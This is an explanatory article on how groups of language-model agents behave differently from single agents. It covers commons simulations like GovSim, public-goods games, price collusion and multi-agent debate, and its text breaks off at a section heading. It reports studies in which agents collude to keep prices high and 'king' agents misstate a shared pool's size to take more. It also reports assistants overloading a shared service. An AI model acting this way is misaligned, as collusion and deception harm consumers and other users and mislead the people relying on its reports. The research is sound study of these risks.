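# Group behaviour of language-model agents that no single agent shows

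## When does a behaviour belong to the group and not to its members?

Research on the group behaviour of language-model agents studies what happens when several AI systems built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, act in the same place or on one another. It borrows from economics, social psychology and statistical physics. Such groups sometimes do things that none of their members does alone. For example, they may use up a resource that all of them need, agree on a wrong answer, settle on an opinion their members did not start with, or keep prices high without agreeing to. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, although those systems will soon deal with one another. Such tests can miss a pattern that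 appears only in groups.

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a role, information and a set of choices as text, and whose output other software carries out as an action or passes to another agent. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" for any single model that has a role from a prompt, the text that instructs it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) has a slightly narrower definition, models "autonomously using tools in a loop", in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The wider sense covers both a model that states one opinion in an experiment and a model that writes software for hours.

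### How agents come to affect one another

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents by four things: the agents, the environment they share, which agents can send messages to which, and the rule that directs the work and combines the outputs. Most of the arrangements researchers study differ in the last three.

Agents in a shared environment can affect one another without exchanging messages, because each one changes what the others find. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of several copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, editing the same codebase, where one copy's changes may clash with another's. A market is a special kind of shared environment, in which sellers watch each other's prices and buyers respond. In a discussion, agents read one another's answers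 or opinions and then give their own again.

A team with roles divides one job among its members. *Agent team* (Rijo, 2026) describes the common commercial form, in which agents claim tasks from a shared list and message each other directly, usually under a lead agent. The book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such teams, where the designer sets the structure and asks how well it performs, from open-ended settings, where the researcher sets only the local rules and asks what structure the agents produce.

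Multi-agent systems in use vary widely in size. Anthropic's Research feature answers complicated questions by searching the web. A lead agent plans the work, starts several subagents that search at the same time, and writes the answer from what they return. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem within days, and it now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, with tools for sending messages.

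### Three comparisons

A group effect is a pattern in the behaviour of several interacting agents that does not appear when one agent or several unconnected agents get the same task. To claim one, researchers have to compare the interacting agents with a single agent and with an independent baseline. In the baseline, the same agents answer or act without seeing each other, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines the results.

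To tell whether discussion helps a group, we need to compare it with the same agents working separately. In an invented example, one agent answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and five copies of it get 78 right after discussing each question. If the copies instead answer separately and the majority's answer is taken, they get about 84 right, provided their mistakes are independent, because three or more of the five are seldom wrong on the same question. The discussion group therefore does better than one agent but gets about six fewer answers right than the vote.

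On harder questions, where one agent is right 40 times in 100, the silent vote is right only about 32 times. Someone who compared only the single agent with the group would then make the opposite error and blame conversation for a drop caused by voting alone.

These vote figures assume that the copies err independently, which is often false because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all five copies err on the same 30 questions, the vote stays at 70 and the discussion's 78 is a real gain. Researchers therefore have to run the independent baseline, because they can't calculate it from the single agent's score.

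Comparing a group with a single agent is also harder when the group uses more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). Anthropic reports that its Research system, with a stronger model in the lead and cheaper ones as subagents, beat the stronger model working alone by 90.2% on an internal test. It also reports that single agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. On a separate web-browsing test, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help to use enough tokens. The improvement is a good reason to build them, but weak evidence that interaction between the agents contributes much.

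*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that would settle such cases: the group's performance divided by the best performance a single agent reaches on the same total budget. A ratio above 1 indicates a gain from working together; otherwise, the extra resources explain the result.

Kim and colleagues ran nearly the full set of comparisons. They tested one agent, unconnected agents and three kinds of connected team on six benchmarks, with the same tools and matched limits on total steps. On a financial-analysis benchmark, a team under a coordinating agent scored 80.8% higher than one agent. Unconnected agents scored 57% higher than one agent, so most of the team's gain did not depend on connecting the agents.

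On a planning benchmark set in the game Minecraft, a single agent scored 0.568, unconnected agents 0.170, and the best connected team 0.346. Interaction doubled the score of the unconnected agents, but the team still scored 39% below the single agent, so whether the group helped depends on the baseline. Part of the loss came from teams splitting short sequences of steps into needless subtasks. In the transcripts, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the only necessary work.

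The unconnected agents in this study are a rather weak baseline, however. Voting is the main way independent answers correct each other, but the software joined the agents' outputs end to end without a vote. Each agent also had only a share of the step budget.

In some tasks, the connection between agents can't be removed because the task depends on it. In Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), groups of agents guessed whole numbers whose sum had to match a hidden target. The agents exchanged no messages and were told only whether the group's sum was too high or too low. If ten agents all respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses by five, the sum falls by fifty and overshoots the target, so they all raise their guesses after the next signal. To succeed, some agents must change their guesses while others keep theirs.

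Riedl tested whether a group was more than a collection of individuals by shifting the agents' records in time against one another. This kept each agent's own sequence of guesses but broke the alignment in time between agents, so any structure that disappeared must have come from coordination. Groups with a plain prompt showed joint patterns over time but little alignment towards the target. This alignment towards the target appeared when each agent had a persona and was told to think about what the others might do.

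Testing a single agent can still be useful. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, could predict group outcomes from a single agent as long as they measured it in the social context in which it would act. The reason is similar to the argument Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) make in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, that group behaviour comes from how a model's prior knowledge and values interact with the situation other agents create.

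### A bad result without a bad intention

Some group effects can occur without any change in how individual members behave. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses as motivation a case in which AI assistants with different users share an online service of limited capacity and affect one another only through it. Suppose there are two assistants, A and B, and each can either pace its requests or flood the service. The invented numbers below show how many tasks each assistant finishes per minute, with A's first.

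| | B paces its requests | B floods the service |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces its requests** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A floods the service** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A finishes four tasks by flooding and three by pacing. If B floods, A finishes two by flooding and one by pacing. Flooding is better for A either way, and the same holds for B. So both flood, and each finishes two tasks instead of the three they would each finish if both paced.

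"Both flood" is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. If one assistant went back to pacing while the other kept flooding, it would drop from two tasks to one. "Both pace" is not an equilibrium, since either assistant could go from three tasks to four by flooding instead. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant does better by making a certain choice, but all of them end up worse off when they all make it than if none of them did.

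Neither assistant intended any harm. Each followed its user's request to get the work done quickly, and neither user asked for an overloaded service. Testing one assistant alone would not have revealed a problem, because flooding an otherwise empty service is efficient and hurts nobody. The overload therefore belongs to the group, although the choice to flood the service belongs to each assistant. In a discussion, by contrast, the interaction may change the agents' choices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* cites a similar case outside the laboratory, in which AI crawlers competing to download training data from small code-hosting sites accidentally knocked some of the sites offline.

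Hammond and colleagues conclude that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge. They distinguish such conflict from miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, and from collusion, in which agents cooperate when we would prefer they did not.

The table can also illustrate collusion between two sellers, if "pace" means charging a high price, "flood" means undercutting, and the numbers are profits. The sellers do best together when both keep prices high, while their customers do best when the sellers fail to do so. Cooperation would save the shared service but hurt buyers in the market, so nobody can tell from the payoffs which outcome is bad without first deciding whose interests count.

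In most of the experiments, the agents choose repeatedly. When participants can see earlier choices and respond to them, restraint may be in an agent's own interest, because an assistant that floods today can expect flooding in return tomorrow. Patient participants may then sustain mutual restraint as an equilibrium of the repeated game. Researchers therefore often use the equilibrium of a single round as a fixed reference point and measure how far a group departs from it.

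### Three meanings of "individually aligned"

Much of the interest in group effects comes from the claim that aligned agents can form a misaligned group. An agent counts as individually aligned when it meets a stated standard of behaviour when tested alone. The studies behind the claim use different standards, and what each shows depends on its standard.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told pricing agents in everyday language to maximise their firm's long-term profit. The instructions contained no hint of collusion, and the agents could communicate only through the prices they set. Prices still rose above the one-round equilibrium, which harmed consumers, whom the instructions did not mention. The experiment is good evidence that a group of agents can harm outsiders even when each agent is aligned in the sense that it follows its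 instructions. It cannot show that agents abandon their scruples when they interact with other agents, because the operator asked for profit and the agents pursued it.

Shen and colleagues use a stricter standard, the model developer's published specification. For Anthropic's Claude models, this is a document called a constitution, which sets out how the models should behave. Shen and colleagues gave the same business tasks to one model and to a team of copies with different roles, then graded both against the constitution. If the single agent follows it and the team follows it less closely, the drop arises somewhere in the organisation. They claim only to measure departure from a developer's document, not to judge ethics more broadly.

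An agent may also count as aligned because it holds to its own default answer. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) let populations of agents choose between paired opinions and call a population misaligned when it settles against the models' own leaning. Some of the pairs are political and a few are trivial, such as cats against dogs. The standard has no moral content, so a population that abandoned a harmful default for a decent answer would also count as misaligned. De Marzo and colleagues infer the leaning from answers that agents gave while looking at a list of their peers' opinions, not from agents answering alone. The experiment supports the claim that a majority can hold a group away from where its members lean, but not that the group ends up somewhere dangerous.

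A single agent can meet one of these standards while failing another. In one of Shen and colleagues' tasks, an agent is asked to plan how to raise a regional bank's profits, an aim that a real lender once pursued through discriminatory lending, for which it paid a large settlement. An agent that produces a discriminatory plan follows its instructions but violates its specification, while one that refuses the task may do the opposite.

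All three standards apply to individual members, and none describes what the group as a whole is working towards. A group's composite objective is the goal that its joint behaviour serves, whether or not any member was given that goal. For example, suppose two pricing agents each pursue their own firm's profit and arrive near the price that a single owner of both firms would charge. Their composite objective is the firms' combined profit, although neither agent had that goal.

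## Why do agents exhaust a resource that all of them need?

The overloaded service in the example above recovers as soon as the assistants slow down, but an overused fishery or pasture may not. Economists call fisheries and pastures common-pool resources. Everyone can draw on the stock, and it regrows only if enough is left, so overuse today leaves less for tomorrow. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder keeps the whole profit from an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems under rules they made themselves. Groups of language-model agents have both ruined and preserved shared resources, sometimes under the same rules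 when the model or the wording of the prompt differed.

### Five fishermen and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the simulation that much of the later work starts from. Five agents, all running on the same model, play fishermen who share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent privately decides how many tons to catch, and the software carries out all the decisions at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the software hands out the fish ton by ton at random until none are left. A moderator then announces what each agent caught, and the agents discuss it freely in a group chat. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to a maximum of 100 tons. A run lasts twelve months unless the stock falls below 5 tons, after which nobody can catch anything more. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with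 shepherds who share a pasture and the other with factory owners who pollute the same river.

The sustainability threshold is the most that the group can take in one month without the stock being smaller in the next. If h(t) is the stock in month t and g is the factor by which the leftover stock grows, the threshold is

f(t) = max { x : g · (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

Because the fish double, g is 2 and the condition reduces to x ≤ h(t)/2, so the group can take up to half of the fish in the lake. When the lake is full, that is 50 tons, or 10 for each agent.

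If each agent takes 12 tons instead of 10, the five catch 60 tons in the first month, the remaining 40 double, and the second month starts with 80. They catch 60 again, 20 remain, and the third month starts with 40. The agents then try to catch another 60 tons and empty the lake. Each ends up with about 32 tons, whereas at 10 tons a month each would have caught 120 over the year.

An agent that cares only about its own income has a reason to take more than its share if it expects the others to make up for it. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The next month starts at 80 tons, and the group can bring the lake back to 100 by catching only 30, or 6 each. All five give up 4 tons that month, but only the overfisher has gained 10. Greed alone would not lead an agent to empty the lake in the first month, since each would get only 20 tons and never fish again. But an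 agent that expects the others to grab all they can has no reason to hold back, because they will take whatever it leaves. Everyone emptying the lake is therefore a Nash equilibrium, although all five would be far better off sharing it.

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues ran fifteen models through each of the three versions five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, sustaining the stock for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs (53.3%). Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Eight of the thirteen models in the main results never lasted the year. Most of these emptied the stock in the first month, leaving each agent with 20 units, a sixth of what was available.

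### Were the agents cooperative to begin with?

The agents in GovSim were not individually cooperative, though the simulation can look like a case of cooperative agents ruining a commons together. That would be a striking group effect. Piatti and colleagues worded the instructions to encourage neither cooperation nor greed. They told each agent that it earns a thousand dollars per ton of fish and that every fisherman's goal is to optimise his own income in the long run, but did not ask it to care about the lake or the other agents.

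The models also did badly when tested alone. Piatti and colleagues gave each model 150 problems in which it had to choose a catch without discussion, and none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Individual models therefore lacked restraint even before they joined a group.

The timing of the agents' conversations supports this reading. The agents can't talk to each other until after the first harvest, so the groups that collapsed in the first month did so through five separate decisions, and at that point a real group is the same as the independent baseline. Conversation can't have caused these collapses, but they are still a collective result, because no single agent's 20 tons would have emptied the lake.

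Piatti and colleagues blame weak foresight more than greed. They conclude that most models fail to work out what their own catch will do to the stock once the others act too. They gave the models four short tests and calculated R², the share of the differences in group survival time between models that each test score accounts for. R² was 0.69 for understanding the rules, 0.76 for calculating the sustainable threshold when the problem stated that everyone would catch the same amount, 0.82 for calculating it when the model had to form its own belief about what the others would do, and 0.92 for making the sustainable choice in isolation. These figures fit the explanation but don't establish it, because stronger models tend to do better on all such tests and their groups would survive longer even if only one of the skills mattered.

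An experiment on the prompts provides better evidence. Piatti and colleagues put one sentence into each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. The sentence applies what psychologists call universalization, which is judging an action by asking "What if everybody did that?", as moral philosophers have long done. Groups given the sentence survived four months longer on average, and their efficiency, the share of the possible harvest that they brought in, rose by 24%. This suggests that the agents had failed to foresee the effect of their combined harvests, because the sentence would have made little difference to agents that understood the danger and didn't care.

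But that sentence does the arithmetic for the agent, makes it think about the group, and gives all five agents the same number before they talk. Any group needs some number to settle on, and the agents might have done as well with a rule that included no reasoning about consequences. Piatti and colleagues did not separate these effects.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, changed the fishing game so that housemates had to remove trash that piled up in a shared house, but kept the mathematics the same. Nearly every model now lasted the twelve months, including several that had emptied the lake almost at once. GPT-4o-mini, for example, went from one month to twelve. Poor foresight can't easily explain this, because a model that could not foresee the effect of its choices should have failed in both games. Curvo and colleagues suggest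 loss aversion, a tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The housemates also often discussed taking turns, which no group of fishermen did, and Curvo and colleagues attribute this to what people usually write about household chores. In either case, the agents responded to how the game was described as well as to its mathematics.

Giving one agent the whole lake would be a cleaner test of foresight, because it would have no rivals to fear. Taking 50 tons a month would yield 600 tons after a year, while taking everything in the first month would yield 100. If the agent still overfished, the collapse of a group would come from the same planning error in all five agents. If it managed the lake well, the collapse would come from the effect of the other agents on its behaviour. The choice in isolation comes close to this test, but the agent there is still one of five fishermen.

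In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) asked six newer models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that earns more over several rounds. Each model chose correctly on 92% to 96% of 50 questions. Picking the better of two plans is easier than managing a stock for a year, but the scores make it unlikely that these models overuse a resource because they don't know that preserving it earns more.

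### Newer models

All of the 2024 models have successors, and later results are mixed. Curvo and colleagues repeated the fishing version, the easiest of the three, with three runs per model. The same models passed and failed as before. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o lasted the full year in every run, while the fish stock collapsed within two months with GPT-3.5 and the Llama models. Of the new models tested, DeepSeek-V3 caught almost exactly the sustainable amount, and GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month. When given the universalization sentence, GPT-4o-mini lasted all twelve months and caught the full 120 tons per agent.

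Agents that survive can still manage the resource poorly. GPT-4o's agents lasted the year but caught only 71 tons each because they were too cautious. The universalization sentence raised that to 116 tons, so it helped agents to fish more as well as less. Curvo and colleagues also translated the instructions into Japanese because of the emphasis on harmony in Japanese culture, but this changed little.

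Groups of equal agents did much better in Borah's simulation, SovSim, where four agents share a pool of 120 dollars that doubles each round up to that limit. Without talking, groups of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and o3 kept the pool from running out for twelve rounds in all five runs. Only o4-mini failed, in three of its five runs. GPT-4o-mini had emptied GovSim's lake in the first month. But SovSim rewards restraint directly, so these results don't show that the problem is solved for these models. An agent that takes three dollars earns one point, but if it leaves them in the pool, all four agents immediately earn three quarters of a point each. In GovSim, an agent that leaves a fish in the lake gains nothing from it until the fish has reproduced. SovSim also limits equal agents to 30 dollars each per round.

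*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a harder version of the fishing game. Each agent needs seven units a round, and one that runs short and has no savings drops out for good. With a full lake, the five agents need 35 units a round and can sustainably take 50. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. When the agents could talk but make no binding rules, at least one agent survived to round twelve in 29 of 40 runs, but all five survived in only 21. These models were one to two years newer than those in the original experiment, yet nearly half of their groups lost a member they could easily have fed.

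### When thinking longer means giving less

In some experiments with public-goods games, agents built on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated less than agents built on other models. The extra reasoning should have helped if agents overuse resources because they can't see the consequences.

In a public-goods game, players pay into a common fund instead of taking from a common stock. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play such a game for fifteen rounds. In each round, an agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The software multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and shares them out equally. If all seven agents are in the same group, each contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, tokens to the agent that gave it. The game is therefore a social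 dilemma, in which each agent does best by giving nothing. Agents also choose in each round whether to join a group whose members can reward or punish each other.

The models without extended reasoning contributed more than all the reasoning models. Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted. GPT-4o-mini gave 14.9, DeepSeek-V3 14.3 and GPT-4o 13.7. Among the reasoning models, o1-preview gave 9.2 and o1-mini gave 5.4, and o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less in 69% of its decisions.

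These models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and one comparison within the study gave the opposite result. OpenAI's o3-mini can run at three levels of reasoning effort, and it contributed 9.3 tokens at the lowest, 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. An experiment in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also held the model fixed, but there reasoning reduced giving. GPT-4o played a single round in groups of four and either gave its whole endowment or kept it. The rate of giving fell sharply when the prompt made the model reason step by step, and it also fell when the model reconsidered its decision.

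The number of rounds may explain part of the conflict. In a game played once, a player that cares only about itself does best by keeping the money, and a model that reasons carefully is more likely to work this out. When the game repeats, restraint can benefit the player, so careful reasoning may lead the model to hold back. Rehm's results fit this account. When the lake was too small to feed all five agents, letting the models reason at length raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%. But o4-mini, a reasoning model, was also the only one that exhausted Borah's pool when the agents were equals. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from the earlier experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation, which fits this evidence better than the claim that reasoning destroys cooperation.

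### Bosses, kings and assigned friends

So far all members of a group have had the same rights. Borah let one of his four agents move last, after seeing what the other three had taken. In the boss version, this agent could take up to 30 dollars, like everyone else. In the king version, it could take everything that was left. In the harshest version, the king also announced the size of the pool at the start of each round, and the others knew only what it told them. The table shows the share of runs, out of five, in which the pool lasted twelve rounds.

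| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the eleven models Borah tested, a boss cut the survival rate by 34.5%, a king by 72.7%, and a king who announced the size of the pool by 87.3%. The kings who announced it misstated the size in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it, which led the others to take less and left more for the king.

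Long-term self-interest can't explain much of this. Suppose the three other agents each take their fair share of 15 dollars, leaving 75. A king that also takes 15 earns 20 points a round and 240 over the game, while one that takes all 75 earns 25 points and ends the game. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left on average, and the pool collapsed after one round every time. Yet the same model chose a sustainable amount in every question of a separate test, and also did so in the game when all agents were equal. GPT-4o's kings, by contrast, took little until the last round, when taking more could no longer reduce their future earnings.

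The king's subjects changed their behaviour too. GPT-5 agents took more than their fair share in 8% of their decisions as equals and in 64% as subjects, and they often concluded in their written reasoning that restraint was pointless if the king could take the rest. The resource therefore collapsed both because the king took too much and because the subjects expected the king to do so. This is closer to a true group effect than anything in the original GovSim, because the same models had managed the resource successfully as equals.

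Models are trained on many stories about greedy kings, so the agents might have been imitating those stories. Borah tested this by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The results hardly changed, so the power to take the remainder mattered rather than the labels.

Telling agents how they regard each other does affect how well they manage a shared resource. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, kept GovSim's rules and added a passage about these relationships to each agent's instructions. Some groups were told that their members all liked one another, trusted one another or were open to one another's proposals, and others were told the opposite. With three agents per group, the friendly groups did clearly better than the hostile ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, on a score that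 mainly rewards survival and restraint.

Whether a friendly passage is better than no passage depends on the model. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way, while Llama-3.3-70B improved greatly in some arrangements. Its score rose by 41 points when the passage said that the agents were open to each other's proposals and linked them in a chain, but by only 0.3 when the same passage linked them in a tree. A passage saying that all relations were neutral led to lower scores than no passage in 11 of 12 comparisons. Even a "neutral" prompt therefore influences the result, and a survival rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

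### What talk, punishment and rules achieve

Discussion helps agents conserve a shared resource, within limits. Piatti and colleagues removed the monthly discussion for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of their runs. Overuse of the resource rose by 21% according to one passage of the paper and 22% according to another. In most conversations the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one, and more than half of what they wrote was negotiation. Only about 1% was excuses for their own behaviour or punishment of others.

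Since the agents talk only after they have fished, an agreement may come too late. Curvo and colleagues showed this by mixing models in one group. A single GPT-4o-mini among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month but complied after the others told it that the limit was 10 tons each, and the group lasted the year in every run. With two GPT-4o-minis and three DeepSeek-V3s, the overfishers also cut back after the talk, but the lake had lost so many fish by then that only one run in three survived. With three GPT-4o-minis, the fish were gone after the first month. The other members also matter. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months on average.

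An agreement may also fail when an agent that was not part of it joins the group. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents fish for three months, then added a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average catch per agent fell by nearly half. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to fish less, but the agents had no other means of stopping it.

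Human groups often rely on punishment to sustain cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language-model agents with human players in a public-goods game. When people could pay to fine low contributors, their contributions in the last round rose by roughly twelve tokens, but the same option slightly lowered contributions among the agents. Agents who gave more were also fined more, so the agents did not learn from the fines to give. People who punish generous players are often taking revenge for an earlier fine, but the agents showed almost no such pattern from one round to the next.

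Punishment can also cost a group more than it brings in. In the game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, punishing another player costs one token and takes three from that player. Everyone starts the punishment stage with 20 extra tokens, so each agent earns 40 tokens if nobody contributes or punishes. At its highest reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which would have earned its agents between 47 and 48 tokens each if they had neither punished nor rewarded each other. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have earned with no contributions and no punishment. The models that cooperated best hardly punished and mostly gave rewards.

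Binding rules are another remedy, and Rehm let the agents write their own. After each harvest, an agent can propose a law as a short computer program, such as one that caps catches or moves savings from one member to another. The software tests the program on a copy of the game, the agents vote on it, and a law that wins a majority applies in every later round. When fish were plentiful, the number of runs in which nobody starved rose from 21 to 30 out of 40 with laws. This difference is statistically significant on its own (p = .035), but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made (p = .211). The laws probably helped, but 40 runs are too few to be sure.

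Laws did not help when fish were scarce. In Rehm's harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can yield 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five. The group can survive only by drawing on savings or losing a member. With laws, one run in 40 ended without anyone starving, and without them none did. Agents often proposed laws that would expel someone, but when the software's preview named the agent who would be expelled, only 1.6% of these proposals passed. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when the law would expel another agent and 3% of the time when it would expel the proposer.

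The agents' votes depended heavily on how the ballot presented the law. In a controlled test, Rehm put the same expulsion law to a vote in two forms. It got 8% of the votes when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, and 55% when it took effect only in a later crisis. When one agent could pass laws alone, every expulsion passed, but only 15% of the groups avoided starvation, so the vote was not the only obstacle.

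A starting reserve of 100 units in a common treasury did better, with 27.5% of groups succeeding. Longer reasoning produced the same gain, but all eleven of its successful groups had expelled someone. With the reserve, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members, because they had something to share out. For groups that couldn't live on what the resource yielded, a reserve helped more than a better way of making rules.

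Rehm's laws are one of several kinds of binding commitment. *CoopEval* (2026) compares four families of mechanism in four social dilemmas with six models. According to *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), the mechanisms that worked particularly well among capable models in that comparison were contracts and mediation, which lets players hand their decision to a neutral third party. *Financial Fragility* also notes that such comparisons mostly ignore what the mechanisms cost. The o3-mini agents whose punishments left them with 37 tokens show how large that cost can be.

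## Why can a group of agents talk itself into a wrong answer?

The fishermen in GovSim competed for the same fish, but agents answering a factual question together lose nothing when another agent is right. Even so, they can reach a worse answer by discussing the question than by voting without discussion.

### Debate, round by round

Most experiments on this use multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues made popular in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) describe the usual form in *Debate or Vote*. Each agent first answers the question alone. In each later round, every agent receives the question again with the others' answers from the previous round, and all the agents write new answers at the same time. After a few rounds, the software takes a majority vote on the final answers.

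Debate can help a group of agents correct a mistake. Suppose three agents work out 17 times 24. Two drop a ten and get 398, and one gets 408. A silent vote returns 398. In a debate, the two agents can read the third's working, find their mistake and change their answer to 408. Du and colleagues reported that debate made answers more factual and better reasoned than a single model's, and many researchers adopted the method. A fairer test compares debate with the independent baseline, which here is a silent vote.

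### What copying does to a vote

Take five agents that answer a yes-or-no question independently, each right 60% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four agents are right. The silent vote is right about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for any single agent.

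If the five agents speak in turn and the last four repeat the first one's answer, the vote is always unanimous, but it is right only 60% of the time, as often as the first speaker. The group never uses the other four agents' own judgments. If only one agent copies the first speaker, the vote is right about 65% of the time. If two copy, the three matching votes already form a majority, so the vote is right 60% of the time however the other two agents vote.

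Each agent in this example is still right 60% of the time. Only the group's vote has become less accurate, so testing the agents individually would not reveal the drop.

An agent that gives way to the others may be reasoning well. Suppose four agents say yes and a fifth says no, each agent is right 60% of the time, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If all five answered independently, the fifth has only about a 23% chance of being right and should switch. If the four copied a single speaker, there is only one independent opinion on each side, and the odds are even. The fifth agent sees four identical answers either way, so it can't tell which case it is in. Using copies of one model makes this harder still, since they often share an error before any of them has spoken.

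The arithmetic leaves out the agents' arguments, however. A debate could beat the silent vote if right answers came with better arguments and so won over more agents than wrong answers did.

### Debate against a silent vote

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of a small open model on seven benchmarks, from arithmetic to professional medicine. They compared a vote on the agents' opening answers with a vote taken after debate. The table shows average accuracy when every agent could read every other agent.

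| Model | One agent | Silent vote of five | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Both models did best with the silent vote, and longer debates did worse than short ones. The gap was widest for Qwen on arithmetic, where one agent scored 81.4%, the silent vote 99.0% and the five-round debate 67.0%. Copying alone can't easily explain why debate did worse than one agent, because a group that copied a random speaker would still do as well as a single agent. Wrong answers probably spread more easily than right ones in the arithmetic debates. Debate won on some benchmarks, such as professional medicine, where Qwen's debaters scored 80.5% and the vote 79.4%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, showed almost no difference on the two benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried, with the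 vote at 94.3% and debate at 94.0% on school mathematics.

Voting can also help agents that are right less than half the time when a question has more than two options, whereas on yes-or-no questions it makes them less accurate. Choi and colleagues prove that a large enough vote on a multiple-choice question will probably pick the right answer if agents are more likely to choose it than any other option. If an agent picks the right one of four options 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time, the most common answer among five independent agents is right about 51% of the time, with ties broken at random.

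To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a tally. An agent with six marks for the right answer and four for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each time it reads an answer, it adds a mark for that answer. If it reads five answers from agents like itself, on average three will be right and two wrong, so its tally becomes nine to six, which is still 60%. In a single debate, five right answers would raise the agent to 73%, and one right answer out of five would lower it to 47%, but over many debates these swings cancel out. The agent's chance of answering correctly is therefore a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value.

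The average accuracy of the individual agents barely changed from round to round. But as in the copying example, their answers grew more alike, and a vote among similar answers gains little.

In the tally model, agents count answers without judging them, so it can't prove that debate is useless in general. It does show that debate is useful only if right answers move agents more than wrong ones do. Choi and colleagues tested this by having the software fix an agent's answer for the rest of the debate once it was correct. Qwen's average over five rounds rose from 71% to 83%, well above the silent vote. A real system has no record of which answers are correct, so they also tried the majority as a stand-in, with each agent adopting the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. Two-round debate improved from 73% to 76%, still slightly below the silent vote.

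### Following a wrong majority

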